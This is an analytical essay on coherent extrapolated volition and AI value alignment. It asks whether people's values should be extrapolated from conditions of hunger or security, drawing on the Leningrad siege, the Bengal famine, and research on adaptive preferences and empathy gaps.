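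A person's "volition" here is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, which can differ from what they decide. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so his volition is to have box B. Yudkowsky wanted to work out volitions on harder questions and for billions of people. He saw coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) only as a first step, since it could be replaced if humanity's extrapolated wishes favored some other procedure. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, he calls CEV far too difficult for the first AI of this kind.

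### What each clause changes

In Yudkowsky's summary of CEV, the clauses "knew more" and "thought faster" change the judge's information and reasoning. In the besieged apartment house, knowing more would correct the false rumour about the old couple's parcels, and more thought might reveal a safer way to deliver a loaf, but neither would end anyone's hunger.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" changes people's motives. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. If Fred would be horrified by the murder once his hatred had faded, Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. The clause could also correct for hunger. Dima was ashamed of eating his daughter's millet, so the father he wished to be would presumably have left it alone. But the clause relies on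 the person's own wishes, so it would not correct for hunger if hunger had also changed what kind of father Dima wished to be.

The phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the AI would have to predict how people would influence each other. Yudkowsky didn't want it to extrapolate someone making decisions "alone in a padded cell", because real people change through contact with others. The AI could discard influences that people would judge not worth including, such as trashy television. On the besieged staircase, mutual influence might matter more than any new facts, because neighbours share when they expect others to share. But people would also have to grow up under some set of material conditions. Yudkowsky imagines seeing what your opinion would be after "growing up for fifty years", but doesn't specify those conditions, including whether you would have enough to eat.

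The other clauses concern what the AI does with the results. It should leave people's options open where their extrapolated futures diverge. Where their wishes conflict, it should weigh how strong and clear those wishes are, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. People's own wishes would also determine which of their desires to include and how to interpret or rewrite the procedure.

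In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky never makes food, safety or freedom from poverty a condition of the extrapolation. He starts with "humanity's billions as they exist today", including those who are hungry. He hopes that CEV would provide "emergency first aid" to civilisation, but the AI would provide it after consulting the extrapolated wishes. In his later restatement, he mentions starving people only as people to feed.

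Yudkowsky writes that extrapolation must start "from the foothills of your current self", and the besieged mother may want the reactions she has when hungry to be included. He could reply that omitting such reactions does no harm, because people who don't trust them can wish to have them left out, but that would not apply to her if she wants them included.

Another passage in the paper offers a better solution. Yudkowsky worries that if the AI directly extrapolated infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, they might not want what the rest of us would call a rescue. He suggests that humanity might define a range of acceptable starting states and require other minds to grow into one of them, as a six-year-old would have to reach eighteen before choosing what to become. An AI could treat starving people the same way, extrapolating them only after simulating their recovery.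 Yudkowsky doesn't propose this for hunger, and a starving adult might well object to being classed with infants.

### A population partly at war

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are. Muddle is how much those wishes contradict themselves, as when a man will want a banana only if he doesn't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person's current self. The person would readily agree with wishes at a short distance, need long education and argument to accept those at a medium distance, and find those at a long distance incomprehensible.

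Suppose that when the extrapolation starts, 70% of people are fed and at peace, 20% are starving in a besieged city and 10% belong to the army outside. The AI considers a rule that no army may starve a city. The rule would probably pass. The people at peace favour it, and the besieged favour it passionately. The soldiers oppose it, but they would call it a crime if anyone starved their own families, so their opposition is muddled and counts for less. The rule also only forbids something, and Yudkowsky thought that ruling an outcome out should take less agreement than bringing one about.

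A plan for both sides to live under one government after the war would do worse. A besieged man may come to want reconciliation if his daughter survives the winter and revenge if she dies. If nobody can predict which will happen, his wishes have a large spread. His wife might forgive the soldiers after twenty peaceful years, but she would find that forgiveness incomprehensible today, so the distance is long. The AI should leave the question open. If spread and muddle were this large on every question, Yudkowsky would want the AI to stop safely rather than guess.

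Hardship could also distort how much each person's wishes count. Under the 2004 rules, stronger emotion gives a wish more influence, so a terrified man's demand for bread would count far more than an apathetic man's, although the apathetic man may be closer to death. Yudkowsky had already begun to doubt these rules when he published the paper, and thought they might belong only in a later procedure.

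He was more hopeful about hatred between enemies. He argued that Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but their hatreds point in opposite directions and cancel out, whereas the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone. This argument works for two equally matched enemies. But if both sides also despise the same small group of refugees, their hatred of that group adds up too.

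### Would a forager and a mathematician want the same things?

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2011 post on the online forum LessWrong by a user called XiXiDu, compares a forager who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. XiXiDu argues that the forager might have become a vegetarian mathematician under other circumstances, and that because what people want depends on their circumstances, there is nothing they "really" want for an AI to find. Learning can also replace a person's goals. Someone who used to cooperate may study game theory and start cheating partners, and it isn't obvious that this serves their original goals.

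One commenter answered that these goals are only means to other goals. The hunter wants to feed the tribe, and the mathematician wants status or an interesting problem, so their underlying values may be alike. Duncker would have agreed, but the answer works better for hunting than for questions such as what people owe to outsiders, where Westermarck expected people to keep disagreeing even after they agreed on the facts.

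Another reply was that the AI would ask extrapolated people what their earlier selves should want, as Railton's adviser does, rather than what they want for themselves. Someone can recommend a film without wanting to see it again. That helps if the forager and the mathematician can follow separate advice, but CEV has to shape one world for both of them, since Yudkowsky explicitly includes uncontacted tribes in the population to extrapolate.

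The most useful reply accepted that values depend on circumstances but held that an AI could still extrapolate something more general than what people would choose in one situation. It could look for the principles they would want to use to decide what to do in each kind of situation. But the AI would still have to ask somebody which principles they prefer, and if Morris is right that the way people get energy shapes their values, foragers and factory workers may choose different ones.

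### Coherence first or extrapolation first?

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, thought extrapolation itself might make people disagree more. In the 2014 post *CEV*, he observed that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way. They differ more in how they vote, and most of all in how they would redesign the universe. Extrapolation would make them more like the people they wish they were, which would give these distant ideals more influence. Armstrong therefore suggested first finding a coherent set of wishes for humanity as it is, then extrapolating.

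Commenters replied that everyday life makes people behave alike without making them value the same things. One commenter thought a good extrapolation would show people particular, lived-in situations, which would remove much of the influence of abstract ideology. Another argued that people have learned to cooperate more over time, so extrapolating first would make agreement easier. Someone else objected that CEV is an algorithm and needn't continue any historical trend.

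Armstrong's argument is weaker for a population where many are starving, because hunger can reverse the pattern he describes. In besieged Leningrad, people differed greatly in how they treated their neighbours, though many professed the same ideals. An AI that sought agreement among such people before extrapolating their values would build their present fear and unequal power into the result. Extrapolating their values first, assuming enough food for everyone, might bring them closer to agreement.

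Yudkowsky would let the AI try two orders of evaluation and, if both fail, conclude that humanity wants nothing coherent. He wanted to limit such attempts because a programmer who tries enough procedures will eventually find one that gives the answer they hoped for.

### Starting in 1942

Humanity extrapolated from 1942 might want different things from humanity extrapolated from a more secure year. Yudkowsky considers a similar problem in his later restatement of CEV. He supposes that if the ancient Greeks had put their own values into a superintelligence, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. He wanted CEV to be a procedure that even they could have used without ruining the future. By that standard, an extrapolation from 1942 should turn out well, but it need not match one from another year. In 2004 he accepted that different reasonable versions of CEV might settle on different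 endpoints, and he didn't mind as long as people would like living in them.

The start date also determines whose values are extrapolated, because CEV covers only people alive when it starts. An extrapolation begun in October 1941 would include more than half a million Leningraders who would be dead by the following April. People who kept strictly to the rules were less likely to survive, so the population's average values could change even if no survivor changed their mind.

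A simple model shows when extrapolations from the two dates would converge for people alive at both. Suppose someone gives a neighbour's survival a weight of 0.05 during a siege but wishes the weight were 0.5, and each round of reflection closes half the gap. The weight rises to 0.275, then to about 0.39, and approaches 0.5. Someone who starts at 0.5 in a secure year, with the same wish, stays there, so the starting date makes no difference to the final weight. If the siege also lowered the wish to 0.1, however, reflection would raise the weight only to 0.1. Reflection can therefore undo the effects of hardship on people's conduct or feelings, but may not do so if hardship also changes the standard by which they correct themselves.

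The guilt that many Leningraders felt once they had food again gives some reason to expect that people's extrapolated values would converge. Better information would also help them converge, because wartime hatred often depends on false beliefs. But Barceló found that hostility to wartime enemies showed little sign of fading over the years, and we don't know how many of those people wanted to be rid of it.

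*Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives broader reasons for doubt. People today agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of both. Most people have also done little moral reflection, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. The spread of liberal values may also owe much to chance. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War.

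Like Carlsmith, they doubt that idealization would remove such differences, because people have to decide how much to trust their intuitions and how far to move from their original views. Someone formed by the war might decide these things differently from someone formed by peace. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) discusses the common view that the effects of our actions now will eventually disappear. In the example of the two walkers, small early differences grow instead.

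Extrapolating people into a rich future might not remove the effects of scarcity. Moorhouse and MacAskill take seriously the idea that very rich people may have more left over for others, because self-interested wants are usually satisfied sooner than altruistic ones. But they estimate that billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn. Wealth may also come too late to change someone who grew up without it, if Inglehart is right that security in youth shapes people's values.

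Forethought is more optimistic about bargains between people with different values. When they bargain matters, because the terms depend on how rich and powerful the parties are and what happens if they don't agree. In the winter of 1942, a besieged city would have had little to offer, and its people would have starved without a deal.

These arguments mainly concern what future people will actually believe and do, whereas CEV concerns a prediction that nobody has to live through. Moorhouse and MacAskill also require very precise agreement, because they think small moral differences could eliminate most of the future's value. CEV would need much less agreement to prohibit mass starvation. Extrapolations from 1942 and from a secure year would therefore probably both include that prohibition, but they might well differ on how to treat former enemies and how much to give to strangers.

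Some people are starving in any given year, so a modern extrapolation would include them too. Yudkowsky's later safeguards could affect starving and well-fed people unequally. The extrapolated versions of the AI's builders might reject humanity's combined wishes as too horrible. In that case, he proposes running the process again without the parts of people that would show no concern for others if they had unchecked power. If the AI hadn't first simulated people's recovery from hunger, this filter might remove more from a starving man than from the same man a year earlier.

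### Has the value changed, or only the context?

Most research on aligning AI with human values is less ambitious than CEV, but it faces a smaller version of the same problem. When someone's choices change, an AI needs to determine whether the person now wants something different or wants the same thing in a new situation. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 53 per cent treated values as static. The review counted values as "dynamic" if they changed over time or between situations, so its label doesn't distinguish the two kinds of change. The coders agreed on this classification only 51 per cent of the time.

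McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, separate the causes of change by speed. The context can change between one decision and the next, as when a care robot leaves a patient and meets a relative. A user's priorities change more slowly, and a society's values take years or centuries to change. They call all three "value dynamism", but speed is a poor guide to whether a value has changed or only how people practise it. Using the example of duelling, they say that we still understand honour as a value but practise it differently. This slow change in practice may have left the value in place, while a siege could change someone's values in a few months.

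*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes a case closer to that of the besieged family, in which an employee who values transparency withholds information from a client because a manager says so. Tzeng and Dignum treat this as a short-term compromise and expect people to return to their values over longer periods. An AI that learned only from the employee's conduct that week would draw the wrong conclusion, as would one that studied the mother only in the third month of the siege. But elsewhere they write of values shifting "across time and contexts" without distinguishing change over time from change between contexts.

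*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes the problems of choosing a target for the AI, finding out what people want, and dealing with a target that changes over time. In the siege, finding out what the family wants includes asking whether it still cares about the old couple. If it has stopped caring, the target has moved, and someone must still decide whether the AI should follow it.

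Some recent work gives up the search for a single endpoint. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims to support human flourishing without assuming that it extrapolates to anything coherent. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree under ideal conditions. They want AI systems to behave appropriately in each community and to help people with lasting disagreements live together. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) also argues for this approach over CEV. The 2025 paper lists fitting the context and adapting over time as separate principles, so it comes closer than most to the distinction that matters here.

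An AI of this kind wouldn't need to know what starving people would want if they were fed, but its behaviour would depend heavily on who sets a community's norms. In Bengal in 1943, an AI that followed the norms of household heads might have helped them decide which dependants to stop feeding. Leibo and colleagues allow for widely shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, although they regard it as a human convention rather than a timeless truth. It isn't clear whether such condemnation would protect a wife whose husband had left her to starve.

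*Position* (2026) keeps CEV's interest in idealized wishes but adds minimum requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which apply whatever the extrapolation shows. An AI following CEV alone would lie if it concluded that idealized humanity approved of kindly meant lies. The added requirements would forbid it from deceiving the besieged family about how much flour was left, whichever year the extrapolation started from. They would not settle whether to extrapolate the family's values from when they were hungry or when they were fed.

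## Which background conditions should be held fixed, and which varied?

If they had to choose, most people would probably extrapolate from the fed family. John Rawls gave a well-known reason for this in *A Theory of Justice*, where he said moral theory should start from "considered judgments", the ones people make when their sense of justice is least likely to go wrong. He left out judgments people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other. The mother in the third month of the siege is frightened, and she gains a loaf if she decides she may keep it. Rawls could therefore discount her judgment without assuming it is wrong, just as a court excludes the defendant's brother from the jury whatever he would have decided.

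### The case for judging from security

Rawls's list mentions fear but not hunger, and the evidence that hunger makes people reason badly is mixed. The men in the Minnesota experiment complained that they could no longer concentrate, yet their scores on intelligence tests hardly changed. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Anandi Mani and colleagues tested 464 sugar-cane farmers in southern India before the harvest, when money was short, and again after it. The farmers solved about a quarter more reasoning puzzles after the harvest. But when Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang tested low-income Americans shortly before and after payday, they found no difference. None of these people was as hungry as Leningraders at the worst of the siege. Still, the Minnesota result suggests that starving people may reason well enough when given a puzzle, but have trouble thinking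 about anything except food on their own.

Another worry is that long deprivation may lead people to want only what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, because people with adaptive preferences don't notice their wants changing.

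The economist Amartya Sen often cited a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. Widows had been among the worst-off people in the famine, so Sen doubted that they were really so much healthier and thought they had learned to expect little. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women she met in Andhra Pradesh who had not thought of themselves as malnourished, or felt angry about their lack of clean water, until a government programme gave them something to compare their situation with. If a widow in Singur had also said that men should eat first, both accounts would give us reason to doubt that her view settled the question.

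The philosopher Serene Khader warns against taking this too far in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She argues that people who accept deprivation are often making the best of bad options. A woman who eats last may believe that she deserves less food, or she may know that her husband will beat her if she eats first. Only the first belief reflects a low view of her worth, and outsiders have to talk to her to find out which she holds. Khader counts a preference as adaptive, in the troubling sense, if the person would probably give it up under conditions better suited to human flourishing. This is a sensible test for aid workers, but it assumes that preferences should be judged from those better conditions, so it can't independently support that assumption.

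### What comfortable judges get wrong

Comfortable people are poor judges of how bad hunger, thirst and fear are. In a 2003 study, Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost in the woods without food or water. About six in ten of those who had not yet exercised thought thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger, compared with about nine in ten of those who had just exercised and were thirsty themselves. The hikers' situation s was the same for everyone, and only the judge's condition e differed.

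Loewenstein, Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell extended this work to moral judgement in *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011). Their four experiments covered exposure to cold, sleep deprivation and solitary confinement. According to Carnegie Mellon University, participants judged how painful each technique is and whether it should be prohibited as torture. Participants feeling even a mild version of the pain were more likely than comfortable participants to call the technique torture, or unethical.

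McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein argue in a law article that people who are not in pain, hungry or afraid systematically underestimate those states, and conclude that the legal definition of torture is too narrow because comfortable people apply it. The people in pain might have been exaggerating instead. *Torture*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the experiments, adds that starvation doesn't seem so bad to someone who is full. None of the three techniques involved hunger, so this goes beyond the findings, though the snack experiment makes it plausible.

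A well-fed judge who underestimates how bad hunger is will expect a starving man to endure more of it before taking a loaf. But someone who knows how bad hunger is can still misjudge who should have the food. The experiments therefore give us a reason to ask starving people how bad starvation is, and a weaker reason to let them decide what their neighbours owe them.

Hardship may also make people care more about others who suffer. Daniel Lim and David DeSteno reported in 2016 that people who had lived through more severe adversity tended to be more compassionate and to give more to charity. But this is a correlation, and the effects of war on cooperation were small and uneven, so we can't count on hardship to make people more caring.

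Security can bias people too. Rawls excluded moral judgments from people who stand to gain from them, and a family with plenty of food gains from the view that hungry people must respect property. If we discount a starving mother's view of theft because it benefits her, we should discount her well-fed neighbour's view for the same reason.

### Ghosts and small steps

Carlsmith's 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values* prompted a discussion of how far an idealized self should share our circumstances. One commenter noted that people use morality as a tool for cooperating, as a weapon against rivals, and as a game in which they win status by displaying virtue. Should the idealized self live somewhere people still use morality in these ways? The commenter was evidently the computer engineer Wei Dai, since a later comment in the exchange refers to "my position 4" in Dai's list *Six Plausible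 Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. Dai has since argued that people seldom discuss the status game because admitting to playing it lowers their status.

Carlsmith answered that this, like everything else about the procedure, is up to the person, and usually starts by imagining a ghost that can observe many possible lives, including ones where morality has different functions. The ghost stands outside society, so it has little need to signal or coordinate. It begins with Carlsmith's present values, including a desire for status, but loses interest in Carlsmith's own standing as it looks at the rest of the world. Dai saw no reason to imagine an idealized self that cared less about status without a further argument for idealizing in that way.

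The same objection applies to food. Carlsmith's ghost has unlimited time, energy and patience, so it never needs to eat and, by design, judges as a fed person would. If the starving mother asks why she should defer to a version of herself that can't go hungry, the answer "it's up to you" allows her to refuse.

Another commenter proposed idealizing in small steps, with the people at each step approving the next. We would start by removing obvious obstacles to good judgement, such as the risk of extinction or destructive conflict, and let the people in that safer position decide how to continue. The commenter appears to be the AI researcher Paul Christiano, since Carlsmith's reply mentions the commenter's detailed 2012 post on a similar process, which fits Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). The commenter conceded that even the simplest steps involve value judgements,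 because they can change the balance of power between groups, or between one person's conflicting desires. The method also helps less once the most urgent problems are gone.

For the besieged family, the obvious first steps are to stop the shelling and deliver food. The mother would welcome both, which is an advantage over procedures she might reject. But agreeing to eat doesn't commit her to accepting whatever she will think about the old couple once she has eaten.

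### Seven conditions

None of these writers considers the conditions of judgement one at a time, so the proposals below are original analysis. Fixing a condition means giving every judge the same one, and varying it means asking judges in different conditions and comparing their answers.

We should fix nutrition at a level that lets people follow an argument and change their minds, because a judge made apathetic by hunger may not respond to reasons at all. This excludes the people who know hunger best, so we should preserve what they said while they were hungry, as the Leningrad diaries do, and require the fed judges to respond to it.

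We should hold judges' present safety fixed, so that none of them has to fear reprisals for an honest answer, as Leningraders did when they thought of accusing canteen workers. But we should vary how much danger judges have faced in the past, because people who have always been safe may demand courage that they have never needed themselves.

The relevant facts should be the same for everyone. Whether the old couple gets parcels is a matter of fact, and few people would defend a verdict that depends on a false rumour. The order in which judges learn the facts should vary, because we should trust a verdict less if it changes with the order. Dai lists the possibility that reflection is so sensitive to its starting point that a cup of coffee beforehand could change where it ends.

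We should also vary whether people judge alone or with others. In Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, people gave the majority's plainly wrong answer about a third of the time, and far less often when one other person answered correctly. Contempt for the starving could spread among neighbours in the same way. But someone judging alone may forget what the neighbours are relying on. If people condemn theft in private and excuse it in company, we learn something about the social pressure on them.

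People who have come through a hardship may judge others who fail to cope with it harshly, even though they have experienced it themselves and are no longer under its pressure. In a 2015 study by Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, participants read about an unemployed man who failed to find work and began selling drugs. Those who had got through unemployment themselves judged him more harshly than those who were currently unemployed or never had been. In another of their studies, people who had been bullied showed more compassion than others for a bullied teenager who coped, but less for one who lashed out. A siege survivor may likewise be hard on a neighbour who broke down. We should therefore include judges with and without such memories, and not treat survivors as the final authority.

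Every judge needs to know what resources the family expects, such as a convoy arriving in a week. The judges' own expectations should vary, because someone used to lasting scarcity may see a locked granary as prudent, while someone who has always found the shops full may see it as greedy. If all the judges expected plenty, rules for living with permanent shortage would look like moral failures.

Power over others should be fixed, so that no judge controls the food or depends on someone who does. In Bengal, household heads decided who ate, and we know much less about what their wives thought. One way to correct for this is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks people to choose principles without knowing their position in society. Rawls designed it for societies with moderate scarcity, but we can still ask a husband who should eat first if he might turn out to be the wife. It is less clear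 that wealth by itself corrupts judgement. Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2012 that upper-class people behaved less ethically, but Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle found in large surveys that they were usually more generous.

### Three ways to settle a disagreement

Judges with different memories and expectations may still disagree, and so may fed and starving judges if we consult both. We could accept the verdicts judges reach in one chosen condition, or only those they reach in every condition. Or we could ask fed and starving judges to learn each other's case, and accept only what both then endorse.

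As in the besieged family example, a higher V means a better ranking. Let E be the set of conditions we consult. The survival rule ranks act a above act b only if V(a, s; e) is greater than V(b, s; e) for every e in E. Mutual endorsement applies the same test to two conditions, fed and starving, after people in each condition have heard from those in the other. Hearing from each other can create agreement by correcting a mistake, or end it if both sides had agreed out of ignorance.

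Nobody has tested these selection rules on real fed and starving judges. The table's predictions for three moral norms are also original analysis.

| Moral norm | Fed condition privileged | Survives in every condition | Endorsed in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share more in the hungry season | Accepted | Accepted, unless E includes severe famine | Accepted for ordinary hungry seasons |
| Despise the visibly starving | Rejected | No verdict | Probably rejected |
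| Take bread from a hoarder | Depends on how well the judge understands hunger | No verdict | Accepted if the hoarder has a full cellar, rejected if he has a few days' rations |

If we privilege one condition, we always get an answer, but nobody can correct its mistakes. A fed judge may tell a starving man to go on begging the hoarder for another week because the judge doesn't realise how little time the man has, and the man's own view won't count. Privileging the starving condition instead would fix that error but introduce another, since some starving Leningraders would have approved of despising "dystrophics".

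With the survival rule, we don't have to choose a condition. Carlsmith notes that people who can't agree on a voting procedure may still all reject one under which everybody loses, and fed and starving judges might all reject a plan that wastes food. But often neither a view nor its opposite survives. Contempt for the starving fails because fed judges reject it, yet the view that such contempt is wrong also fails if even one starving judge disagrees. Each condition we add to E can only reduce what survives. Any prejudice that everyone shares also survives. If Bengali household heads believed, fed or starving, that wives should eat last, that belief would survive unless E also included the wives.

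Mutual endorsement works best for seasonal hunger. The Ik go through plenty and shortage every year, so the same people have judged their custom of sharing in both conditions. One man explained that nobody would later help a hoarder, a reason that makes sense in either season. But in a severe famine, there may be nothing left to share and no later season in which to return the favour.

The fed judge and the starving judge both have something to learn about contempt. The fed judge needs to hear how frightening it is to live beside someone who may snatch your ration, and the starving judge needs to consider a neighbour too weak to leave her bed. They could agree that people may guard their bread but don't need to despise anyone to do so. Many Leningraders later felt guilty, which suggests that they would have accepted this if they had not been too numb to consider it at the time.

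The choice of judges matters in the case of a hoarder. An official with a full cellar is fed, and if he counts as a judge, he can veto any norm that lets people take his food. We could exclude him because he has a stake in the outcome, but then we must also exclude the man who wants his bread. Judges from another street might agree that a starving person may take some of the official's surplus after asking for it, but may not take the three days' bread that a hungry woman has saved. This is close to Grotius's view, and stricter than the equal division by force that Hume seemed ready to accept.

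The fed and the starving in a city might agree on something unfair to others, such as seizing grain from villagers who need it. Approval is also easy to produce, as Carlsmith observes about idealization procedures that endorse themselves, so a long enough exchange might persuade either side of almost anything. And the empathy-gap experiments suggest that fed judges can't understand the starving judges' case just by listening. Fasting would still differ from starving, because the fed judges would know they could stop.

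A starving judge who depends on the fed judge for bread may endorse whatever he proposes. Feeding her first would remove that pressure, but she would no longer be judging as a starving person. The nearest practical substitute is to ask the same person when she is starving and again when she is fed. A woman who wrote in her siege diary that she owed the neighbours nothing can read the entry ten years later and argue with it, but she can't reply as a starving person unless hunger returns, as it does for the Ik each year.
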